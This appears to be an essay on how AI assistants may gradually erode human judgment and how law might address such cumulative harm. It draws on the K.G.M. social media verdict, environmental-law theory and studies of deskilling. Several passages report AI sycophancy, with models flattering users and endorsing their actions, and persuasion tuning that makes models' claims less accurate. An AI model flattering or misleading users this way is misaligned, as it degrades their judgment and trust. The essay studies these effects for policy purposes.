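# Regulating the Gradual Effects of AI on Human Judgment

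## Harm without an incident, and what the law needs in order to act on it

Diffuse cumulative harm adds up from many small contributions, spread over many people and many sources, with no single incident that causes it. City smog is a familiar example, since it makes people ill even though no single car trip does. Legislatures and courts have long dealt with such harms, mostly in environmental law, using tools such as caps on total pollution, assessments of combined effects and lawsuits on behalf of the public.

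AI systems may do harm of this kind to human judgment. Judgment here means two practical skills taken together. Epistemic capacity is the ability to find out what is true, to check claims and to notice errors. Decisional capacity is the ability to weigh options and choose for one's own reasons. (Doctors and courts also use "capacity" for a patient's legal competence to consent to treatment. That is a different thing, and a fully competent patient can still be bad at spotting a wrong figure.)

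An AI assistant could wear these skills down in at least two ways. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse after a machine takes over the task. For example, someone who lets an assistant check every figure becomes worse at checking figures over the years. Another is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate, which gives the user less practice at finding out they were wrong. How much of this happens is an empirical question. But the legal difficulty would remain even with perfect evidence, because most injury law starts from one person whom somebody else has hurt.

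### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence suit, the most common kind of injury claim, an identifiable claimant must show that they suffered an injury of a sort that courts recognize, that the defendant committed a breach by failing to take the care it owed, and that the breach caused the injury. In a car crash, all of these elements come from a single event. But negligence can cover much more than car crashes, as a Los Angeles jury showed in March 2026.

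A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. She said an addiction to social media that began in childhood had worsened her mental health struggles. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl reviewed her evidence in the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), which refused the companies' requests to end the case without a trial. K.G.M. offered her own testimony about anxiety and depression as evidence of injury. For breach, she pointed to design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and an expert witness was ready to testify that such features can cause harms like hers. She also claimed that the companies should have warned users. Meta replied that she had never read Instagram's terms of service, so a warning would have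 changed nothing. But her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known of the dangers, which she learned about years too late from a television program.

Her lawyers had a reason to concentrate on design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, shields internet companies from liability for what third parties post, and a claim about harmful posts would have faced this defense.

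That left causation, which Google called "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed and left it to the jury. California jurors use a test called "substantial factor". The state's model instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as anything that reasonable people would regard as having contributed to the harm. It has to be more than "remote or trivial", but it need not be the only cause. A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, covers negligence that combines with other causes, including innocent ones. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026) quoted Meta's public reply that nobody can tie something as complex as teenagers' mental health to a "single app". That is not a full defense, because a company can be liable for its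 part in an illness that has many causes.

The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Jurors never considered whether the platforms were defective products, because the court had held that social media platforms are not products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

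The verdict is not final. Meta asked Kuhl to throw it out, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl denied the companies' post-trial motions in early June 2026. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, and no appeal ruling had appeared by early December. An appeals court could overturn the entire verdict if it accepts Meta's view of Section 230.

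This case also involved no single incident. Kuhl's ruling refers to "the manner in which Instagram interacted with K.G.M. over time", and the jury was willing to consider the combined effect of years of scrolling. So a negligence claim does not fail just because the harm accumulated slowly. K.G.M.'s claim was viable because the effects all accumulated in one person, who ended up with a recognized injury.

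### An invented country

Now take a country in which neither of those things is true. The country is invented, and so is every number in it.

It has 50 million adults, 60% of whom use one of three AI assistants. The assistants account for 50%, 30% and 20% of all use. Researchers give a sample of adults a short text with a planted error and ask them to check it without AI help. Among people who do not use the assistants, 40% miss the error, compared with 50% of users.

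| Group | Adults | Share who miss the error | Adults who miss the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 20 million | 40% | 8 million |
| Users | 30 million | 50% | 15 million |
| Whole country | 50 million | 46% | 23 million |

Four years earlier, before the assistants arrived, 40% of the country's adults, or 20 million, missed the error. Compared with that baseline, 3 million more adults now miss it. Use of the assistants may not be the cause, since something else may have happened over the same years to the sort of people who took up AI. If it is the cause, and if harm is proportional to use, the largest provider accounts for 1.5 million of the 3 million, the middle one for 900,000 and the smallest for 600,000.

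No single conversation did measurable damage. Suppose a typical user has ten conversations a day, or 14,600 over four years. Together, these raised the chance of missing the error by ten percentage points, so each contributed less than a thousandth of a point on average.

It would be hard for anyone in this country to sue. At the non-users' rate, 12 million of the 15 million users who missed the error would have missed it anyway, and no one, including the users themselves, can tell who the other 3 million are. There is also little injury to claim for. A person who fails to notice a wrong number in a paragraph has no diagnosis or hospital bill, and may never learn that they missed it. Breach would also be hard to prove, because all 14,600 answers may have been accurate, polite and exactly what the user asked for.

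Causation is hardest to prove if a court looks at one conversation at a time. Under an optional line in the California instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. If any single conversation were removed, the same person would still miss the same error. A court could help by looking at a user's whole history with one provider, as the jury did for K.G.M., but that would not be enough for a user who can show only a one-in-five chance that the assistant made the difference.

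Users may be the wrong claimants, since the damage may fall harder on others, such as an employer whose bookkeepers let more mistakes through. American courts have already heard a similar claim. Four school districts sued the social media companies over what they had spent on counseling, supervision and disrupted teaching. Kuhl, who let K.G.M.'s claim go to a jury, rejected theirs in the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants’ Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024). Kuhl wrote that negligence law compensates the direct victim and in most circumstances does not extend to others who feel the effects, particularly when their loss is only money. Kuhl quoted an old warning from Benjamin Cardozo, written when he was a New York judge, about "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".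 If public schools could recover, so could private schools, colleges, public health services and employers who lose working days, and the effects on students might continue for years after the companies changed their conduct.

Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that a state appeals court agreed in November 2026 that the districts could not pursue their claims. But in February a federal judge in Oakland had let a Kentucky district's similar claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). Meta settled that case in May, when about 1,200 districts were still waiting, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). Still, Cardozo's worry is a serious one in the invented country. Nearly everyone there deals with someone whose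 judgment has slipped a little, so nearly everyone would have a claim, usually a tiny one.

### Harms that nobody does alone

Philosophers and economists noticed this structure well before AI. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called such harms "accumulative" in *Harm to Others* (1984). Feinberg was defending the principle that the state may restrict conduct to prevent harm to others, and pollution is a hard case for it. If we judge each car trip separately, the principle permits every trip and therefore the smog. If we judge driving as a whole, it allows the state to ban driving, which is absurd because most trips are worth making. Feinberg proposed that the legislature decide how much total pollution is tolerable and divide that amount among polluters. A driver or a factory could then do wrong by exceeding its share.

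On Feinberg's account, whether a single act is wrong depends on a rule about the total, and somebody has to make that rule first. This is a problem for negligence claims. A jury deciding whether an AI company acted carelessly in the invented country has no such rule to apply, and so no total against which to measure the company's share.

Users choose AI assistants freely, and may prefer saving an hour to staying good at proofreading, but those choices may not show that they accept the long-term result. *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a 1966 essay by the economist Alfred Kahn, explains why with the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travelers mostly went by car, bus or plane, and each of those choices was sensible, but the railway lost its passengers and stopped the service. The train had been the one reliable way in and out of town in bad weather, and people had valued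 having it there. They had only ever decided how to travel on a given day. No one asked them whether they wanted to lose the train, and they might well have chosen to keep it.

The parallel with judgment is good but imperfect. Users of an assistant also decide one task at a time, and nobody ever asks them whether they would accept a ten-point higher chance of missing an error in exchange for four years of convenience. However, much of what they lose is their own skill, whereas the railway's passengers lost something they shared. The private loss is more like the loss of fitness in someone who always takes the elevator, which many people think the law should leave alone. Kahn's argument works best for the losses that people share. A country benefits from having many adults who can catch a mistake on juries, in hospitals and at elections, but individual users have little reason to consider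 that benefit when deciding whether to check a paragraph.

*Beyond the individual* (2021), by Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, names these layers. It borrows Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that society at large holds, over and above that sum. Smuha's example is a biased facial recognition system. It wrongs the person it misidentifies, and it wrongs people of color as a group. It also damages an interest that everybody has, whatever their color and whether or not a camera ever scans them, in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

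In the invented country, a user who signs a bad contract because they overlooked a clause may suffer individual harm. The collective harm is that 3 million more adults miss the error. The societal harm also reaches the 20 million non-users, who catch errors as often as before but now live among people who catch fewer.

A skeptic could say that the societal layer is only the sum of individual interests, since a non-user's interest in having competent jurors is itself an individual interest, though very small and very widely shared. This makes little legal difference, because either way the harm to each person is too small to be worth the cost of going to court. Smuha calls this the threshold problem and describes two others. People often do not know that a system has affected them, or cannot prove it (the knowledge gap problem). They can also consent to a practice for their own benefit, which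 weakens the position of third parties who might want to act on their behalf (the egocentrism problem). The invented country has all three problems.

Smuha's definition is in some tension with Feinberg's own treatment of pollution. If harm has to be wrongful, and no contribution is wrongful until there is a rule about the total, then a society without the rule has suffered a loss but, strictly speaking, no harm. This is best read as a reason to make the rule. Somebody then has to decide what the rule protects, which is a job for legislatures and regulators more than for juries.

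### Four things a legal tool has to do

Environmental lawyers have the most practice at regulating this kind of harm. Rebecca Nelson, of the University of Melbourne, draws on cognitive science, economics, public administration and several other fields to explain why such regulation so often goes badly. Her *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (2025) describes problems in which many actors do different things, the effects are hard to predict and build up over a long time, and several bodies of law each cover one piece. The invented country fits most of this description, but its problem is easier in one respect because three companies account for all of the use, whereas thousands of farmers may draw on a single river. Nelson argues that law must perform the functions of conceptualization, information, intervention and coordination to deal with such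 a problem. These four functions are a fair test of any legal tool, including those not designed for AI.

Conceptualization means settling what the law protects, within what boundaries, against what baseline, and how much change is too much. These choices are mostly not technical. Nelson writes that scientific findings can inform them but cannot settle them. The acceptable change to a desert oasis may differ depending on whether people care about it as cultural heritage or as the home of an endangered fish. The same difficulty is greater for human judgment. Lawmakers must decide whether to protect people's ability to catch an error unaided or their ability to catch it with the tools they normally have. In the invented country, the second might have improved while the first declined. A threshold for the 30 million users also has to account for what they gain from every conversation, whereas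 a river gains nothing from being drained.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a regulator finds a loss. The country's rate has fallen six percentage points in four years, but a regulator who begins measuring today will record 46% as normal and find no loss. Nelson notes that there is often no natural equilibrium to use as a baseline, and that an earlier reference point makes the present look more degraded. The reasons for choosing a baseline therefore have to be public.

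Information, in Nelson's sense, covers collecting, sharing and combining data on the condition of the thing protected and on whatever threatens it. Slow change is hard to see, even for experts. Researchers have found "shifting baseline syndrome" among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania. Younger people do not know what conditions used to be like, older people forget, and everyone comes to tolerate worse conditions. Young adults in the invented country who have never worked without an assistant would be in the same position. Luckily, the country has test results from before the assistants arrived. It would also need figures on exposure, meaning how much, how often and for how long people use the assistants. The three companies hold those figures and might well call them trade secrets, and users might object to anyone collecting them.

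Raw totals would not be enough in any case. Nelson points out that withdrawing an amount of water that is trivial for a large river can be catastrophic for a small desert stream. Likewise, an hour a day with an assistant may have little effect on an experienced auditor but a large effect on a student still learning to check things.

Intervention, the part people usually think of as law, consists of rules that change what contributors do. For a cumulative problem, the rules have to keep the total within the acceptable range, and sensible-looking rules can fail to do this. Suppose the invented country required every answer to be accurate and to carry a reminder to verify it. All three companies could comply in every conversation while the failure rate kept climbing, because the rule does not refer to the failure rate.

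Coordination means repeated dealings among governments, companies and others so that the rest of the work gets done. Nelson warns that without it, agencies collect data that do not fit together, and perhaps no institution has the mandate to assemble them. A company acting alone also has limited effect. Even if the largest provider removed its entire contribution and none of its users moved to a rival, 1.5 million of the 3 million would remain.

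The Los Angeles litigation meets this test unevenly. It has a clear object of protection, the health of one named person at a time, but for that reason it cannot address harm to a population whose members are each slightly worse at something. It produces information, since a claimant can question a company's witnesses under oath and call her own experts. It also has some coordination. K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a trial that lawyers select from a large pool so that both sides can learn what the other cases are worth. But the next bellwether, with two teenage claimants, ended in settlements. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reported on November 2 that Snap was finalizing an agreement partway through jury selection, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had reached confidential ones. Thousands of suits are still pending. The teenagers'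 trial counsel, Mark Lanier, who was also K.G.M.'s lead attorney, said that they need "real design changes that protect kids, not case-by-case patches".

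## What studies show about AI use and human judgment

In the invented country, people who have used AI assistants for four years miss a planted error ten percentage points more often than people who do not use them. No real country has a measurement like this. Researchers have run many short experiments, followed doctors for months or a few years, and looked at records of how people use chatbots. Some of this work supports the worry that AI use weakens human judgment, and some contradicts it. Almost none of it covers long, ordinary use like that in the invented country.

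### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the same video and marks anything suspicious. A doctor's skill at finding adenomas is fairly easy to measure by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

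Four Polish centers introduced AI software in late 2021, then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The rate fell at every center, though by very different amounts, according to *The Hospitalist*.

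The patients may have changed, so the study does not establish that three months of AI use can reduce an experienced doctor's skill by a fifth. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. This recorded difference strengthens the result because it should have raised the detection rate. Zhou is concerned about differences that nobody recorded. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

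With the AI switched on, the centers found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, which is less than the doctors had found without help a few months earlier. This is also odd, because the software usually raises detection in randomized trials. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 36.7% without it and 44.7% with it. Perhaps the Polish doctors' skills had declined too much for the software to make up the difference. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the drop has nothing to do with skill.

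Two other teams looked for the same loss and did not find it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese center that had put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years and 4,712 matched patients. However, the doctors may have improved with practice over the same period, which could hide a loss.

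In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 endoscopists in Norway perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, as a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
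|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but most of that disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

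The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a sizable loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a drop of roughly five points, close to the Polish drop. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

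There is a little evidence that learning with AI helps. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

In a US survey that Scientific American described, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, is more cautious and classes the Polish result as a "signal", a finding from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open. That seems about right. Experienced professionals may get worse at a task while AI does it for them part of the time, and nobody has shown that the loss lasts.

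### Less effort and less checking

People can also keep a skill and stop using it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least weekly. The workers gave 936 usable examples of real tasks they had done with AI, and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Overall, they felt that thinking critically took less effort with AI than without it. The more they trusted the AI with a task, the less likely they were to report thinking critically about it, while people who were confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking.

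Lee and colleagues describe some of the workers' thinking as shifting from doing a task to overseeing it. A teacher who wanted a picture for a lesson on hand washing noticed that the AI's image had no soap dispensers, and changed the prompt to get them. In other cases, workers checked answers against outside sources.

The survey is weak evidence that AI reduces critical thinking. It relies on people's own accounts of their thinking and has no comparison group without AI. Workers may also sensibly trust AI more on easy tasks that need little thought, and a person who uses an AI's answer unedited may have examined it carefully first.

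*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had a sidebar assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them, and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% in the control group, even though wrong guesses carried no penalty.

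This first gap was probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying, so more weak solvers stayed in that group. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, the gap was larger again, at 76% against 89%, and the AI group skipped more.

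Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this does not prove that asking for hints or explanations caused the higher score.

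These are the best experiments available on the question, but their conditions are very different from those in the invented country. The sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next morning, or whether it would grow or shrink with daily use. Part of it may be due to missed practice, since the control group had just done another 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided. The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on getting the answers right, so someone who has to finish the work, such as an accountant completing the books, might behave differently.

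The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they already had a favorable view of AI. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

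Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Sánchez recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. However, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in real clinical tools, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

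Wrong advice from AI may not be more harmful than wrong advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians did about as badly with wrong advice when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. If so, a law aimed at AI would address only one source of a much older problem. Training may not be enough to solve it either. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it included no physicians who hadn't taken it.

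### Flattery, persuasion and dependence

Sycophancy can affect people whose skills are intact, because it deprives them of disagreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives. After talking to a flattering model, participants were surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

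That last result matters for regulation because a company that gives users what they prefer may end up flattering them. But the experiments measured what people said right after reading or talking, so they do not show what happens to someone who gets this treatment for years.

Persuasion research has larger samples. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Extra training and instructions could make the models considerably more persuasive, mostly by making them use more factual claims, but also made those claims less accurate. A model can also have some influence without arguing a case. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot that favored one side of an issue. Both the texts and the writers' own opinions shifted toward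 that side.

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs by producing relevant facts on demand. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their evidence with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, which is much longer than most effects in this field last. It is less certain that the conversations improved people's judgment, because someone whom a chatbot has argued out of a false belief may be no better at checking the next claim alone.

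In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's conviction that others are persecuting them, or write an emotional message that the user then sends word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and their share rose over time. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, much as participants did in the sycophancy experiments.

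A rate of one in a thousand is low for any one user. However, the 30 million users in the invented country each have ten conversations a day, so even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 30,000 such conversations every day. The study measured risk rather than injury, because a transcript does not show what the person did afterwards or what they would have done without the assistant.

According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI has also reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about a million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Evidence on AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, some find that chatbots reduce it, and others find no measurable effect on emotional dependence. People with existing problems tend to use AI more, so a link between heavy use and poor mental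 health does not by itself show which came first.

### Where AI helps

AI's record looks much better if a country cares about whether people reach the right answer rather than whether they reach it alone. The largest medical trial here is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, with 105,934 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so detecting more cancers did not mean missing others.

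AI has done less for open-ended reasoning. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helped less here because a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on a scan, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. GPT-4 is also an old model now, though a stronger one would not necessarily help doctors who cannot tell when to believe it.

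Studies of students are especially relevant to judgment because students are still acquiring the skills that an adult might lose. Three randomized trials of AI tutors from 2026 had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with its Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. The stronger students gained the most. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning site Khan Academy. Gains were small and about the same with or without the site's AI tutor, which students seldom opened. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations.

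An AI tutor helped students in Sierra Leone and another hurt students at an American university, but we can't tell why from these trials because the students, subjects and tutors all differed. Students may learn when a tutor makes them do the work, but not when it does the work for them. An earlier experiment with high school students, as described by Liu, Christian and colleagues, fits this explanation. Practice with GPT-4 made the students worse at math once they had to work without it, and a version that guided them step by step partly prevented the harm. If the explanation is right, the harm depends heavily on the tutor's design, and a rule that treated every hour of AI use alike would be a poor one.

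### From individual users to a whole society

Some effects exist only at the level of a group, so testing one person at a time would miss them. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them plot ideas from an AI. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories also resembled each other more, so although each writer had a good reason to use the ideas, the group produced a narrower set of stories. Lee and colleagues point to the same tendency in office work, where people with access to AI produce less varied results for the same task. However, Doshi and Hauser studied one group of writers doing one small task, and a society could have many different AI tools that push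 people in different directions.

For whole populations over years, there is no good evidence in either direction. Bengio and colleagues identify several reasons. Researchers have no agreed definition of human autonomy in dealings with AI, and so no agreed way to measure it. The companies hold most of the data on how people use their products, and outsiders have limited access to it. Few studies follow the same people for long, which makes it hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that individual losses could build up into wider social damage "highly speculative", and add that nobody has methods to detect or measure it. (Repeated tests of a population, as in the invented country, are one candidate.)

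The case for worrying about such a build-up therefore rests on an argument. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that economies, governments and cultures depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people some influence over institutions, even those not run for their benefit. If AI takes over more of these roles, that influence weakens. Institutions could then drift away from what people want without an AI rebellion or any one terrible decision.

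Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares a sudden catastrophe with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms to politics, the economy and public knowledge make each other worse rather than simply adding up. They leave a society so fragile that a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Kasirzadeh argues that the damage may be modest until it passes a threshold.

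Loss of judgment could contribute to both processes, because people who have become worse at noticing errors will also be worse at noticing that an institution has drifted. Some researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues fear that people will lose the skills needed to oversee AI in critical sectors. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest how this loss could reinforce itself. Once people are used to getting answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and more tiring, so they hand more work to AI, which makes working alone feel even worse. Their experiments are consistent with this but lasted only 15 minutes, too short to observe the cycle.

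Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that autonomy could decline even if AI always acted in our interest. As AI became better at making decisions, people would have less reason to make their own, worse ones. They would hand over their choices and then lose the skill of choosing. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well. The argument assumes that nothing could adequately compensate people for losing their autonomy, which no experiment can test. Someone who would happily let a reliable assistant plan their meals and manage their pension may accept all of the paper's empirical claims without considering the outcome a catastrophe.

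There are other reasons to doubt that AI use gradually erodes judgment. Lee and colleagues note that Socrates objected to writing and arithmetic teachers objected to calculators, but add that such fears are sometimes justified. Losing one skill can free up time to learn another. Small losses also add up only if they last. If a person's skill returns within weeks of putting the tool away, four years of use may leave no larger a loss than three months would.

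The colonoscopy studies therefore matter beyond medicine. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after they had stopped using the software, but hardly anyone in the invented country will stop using their assistant. People there will work without it now and then, when the connection fails or an examiner forbids it, which makes them more like the Polish doctors on the days when the AI was off.

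## Measuring a slow change and attributing it to its causes

The people of the invented country will find out that they have become worse at checking only if somebody tests them. Governments usually learn about dangerous products more cheaply, by requiring companies to report what goes wrong. The EU has taken this approach to AI, but it works badly for slow harm.

### Waiting for reports

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". The definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, a company must report as soon as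 it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident.

In the invented country, nothing happened that could start the 15-day period, because every assistant worked as its maker intended and overlooking a wrong number is not an injury to health. The rule also applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for medical devices but usually not general-purpose assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, but that duty also depends on a serious incident.

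Of the four harms, a breach of fundamental rights is the most promising category because its scale matters. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that under draft guidance from September 2025, such a breach counts only if it is significant and large-scale. A change affecting three million people is certainly large-scale, but EU law contains no right to keep one's proofreading skills. The draft also uses a but-for test of causation (European Commission, 2025), under which something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented country, removing any one conversation would not have prevented the harm.

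A looser definition of "incident" would not help much, as the history of drug safety shows. For decades, drug regulators have collected doctors' reports of suspected side effects, which work well for detecting rare, unusual injuries. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The defect was normally so rare that a few cases caused alarm.

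Reports are much worse at detecting a rise in something common. The arthritis drug Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and increased the risk of heart attacks. But older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one. The decisive evidence came from a randomized trial, in which heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common on Vioxx as on a placebo. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug in 2004, after millions of people had taken it.

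Missed errors are far more common than heart attacks. If all 23 million people who missed the planted error reported it, about 20 million of the reports would describe mistakes that had nothing to do with AI, and the reporting office could not tell which ones. In practice, the office would probably receive no reports, because people who miss an error don't know they missed it.

### Testing everyone, or enough of them

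The alternative is to give a random sample of adults the same test every year. The share of the invented country's adults who catch the error fell from 60% to 54% in four years, or 1.5 points a year. To detect a change that small, a survey needs enough people for the fall to stand out from the luck of the draw. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% "power", meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that is real. A good approximation for the number of people in each wave is

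n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the share who catch the error at the start and d is the change to be detected. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p = 0.60 and d = 0.015, the formula gives 2 × 0.24 × 7.84 / 0.000225, or about 16,700 people per wave.

The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so waiting for a larger change saves a lot of money. Detecting the full six-point fall after four years takes only about 1,050 people per wave, while detecting the fall after one year takes 16 times as many. That is a big survey, though many countries run bigger ones to measure unemployment. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy, samples around 5,000 people in most countries roughly once a decade. A sample of that size could reliably detect a fall of about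 2.7 points, but it might do so ten years late.

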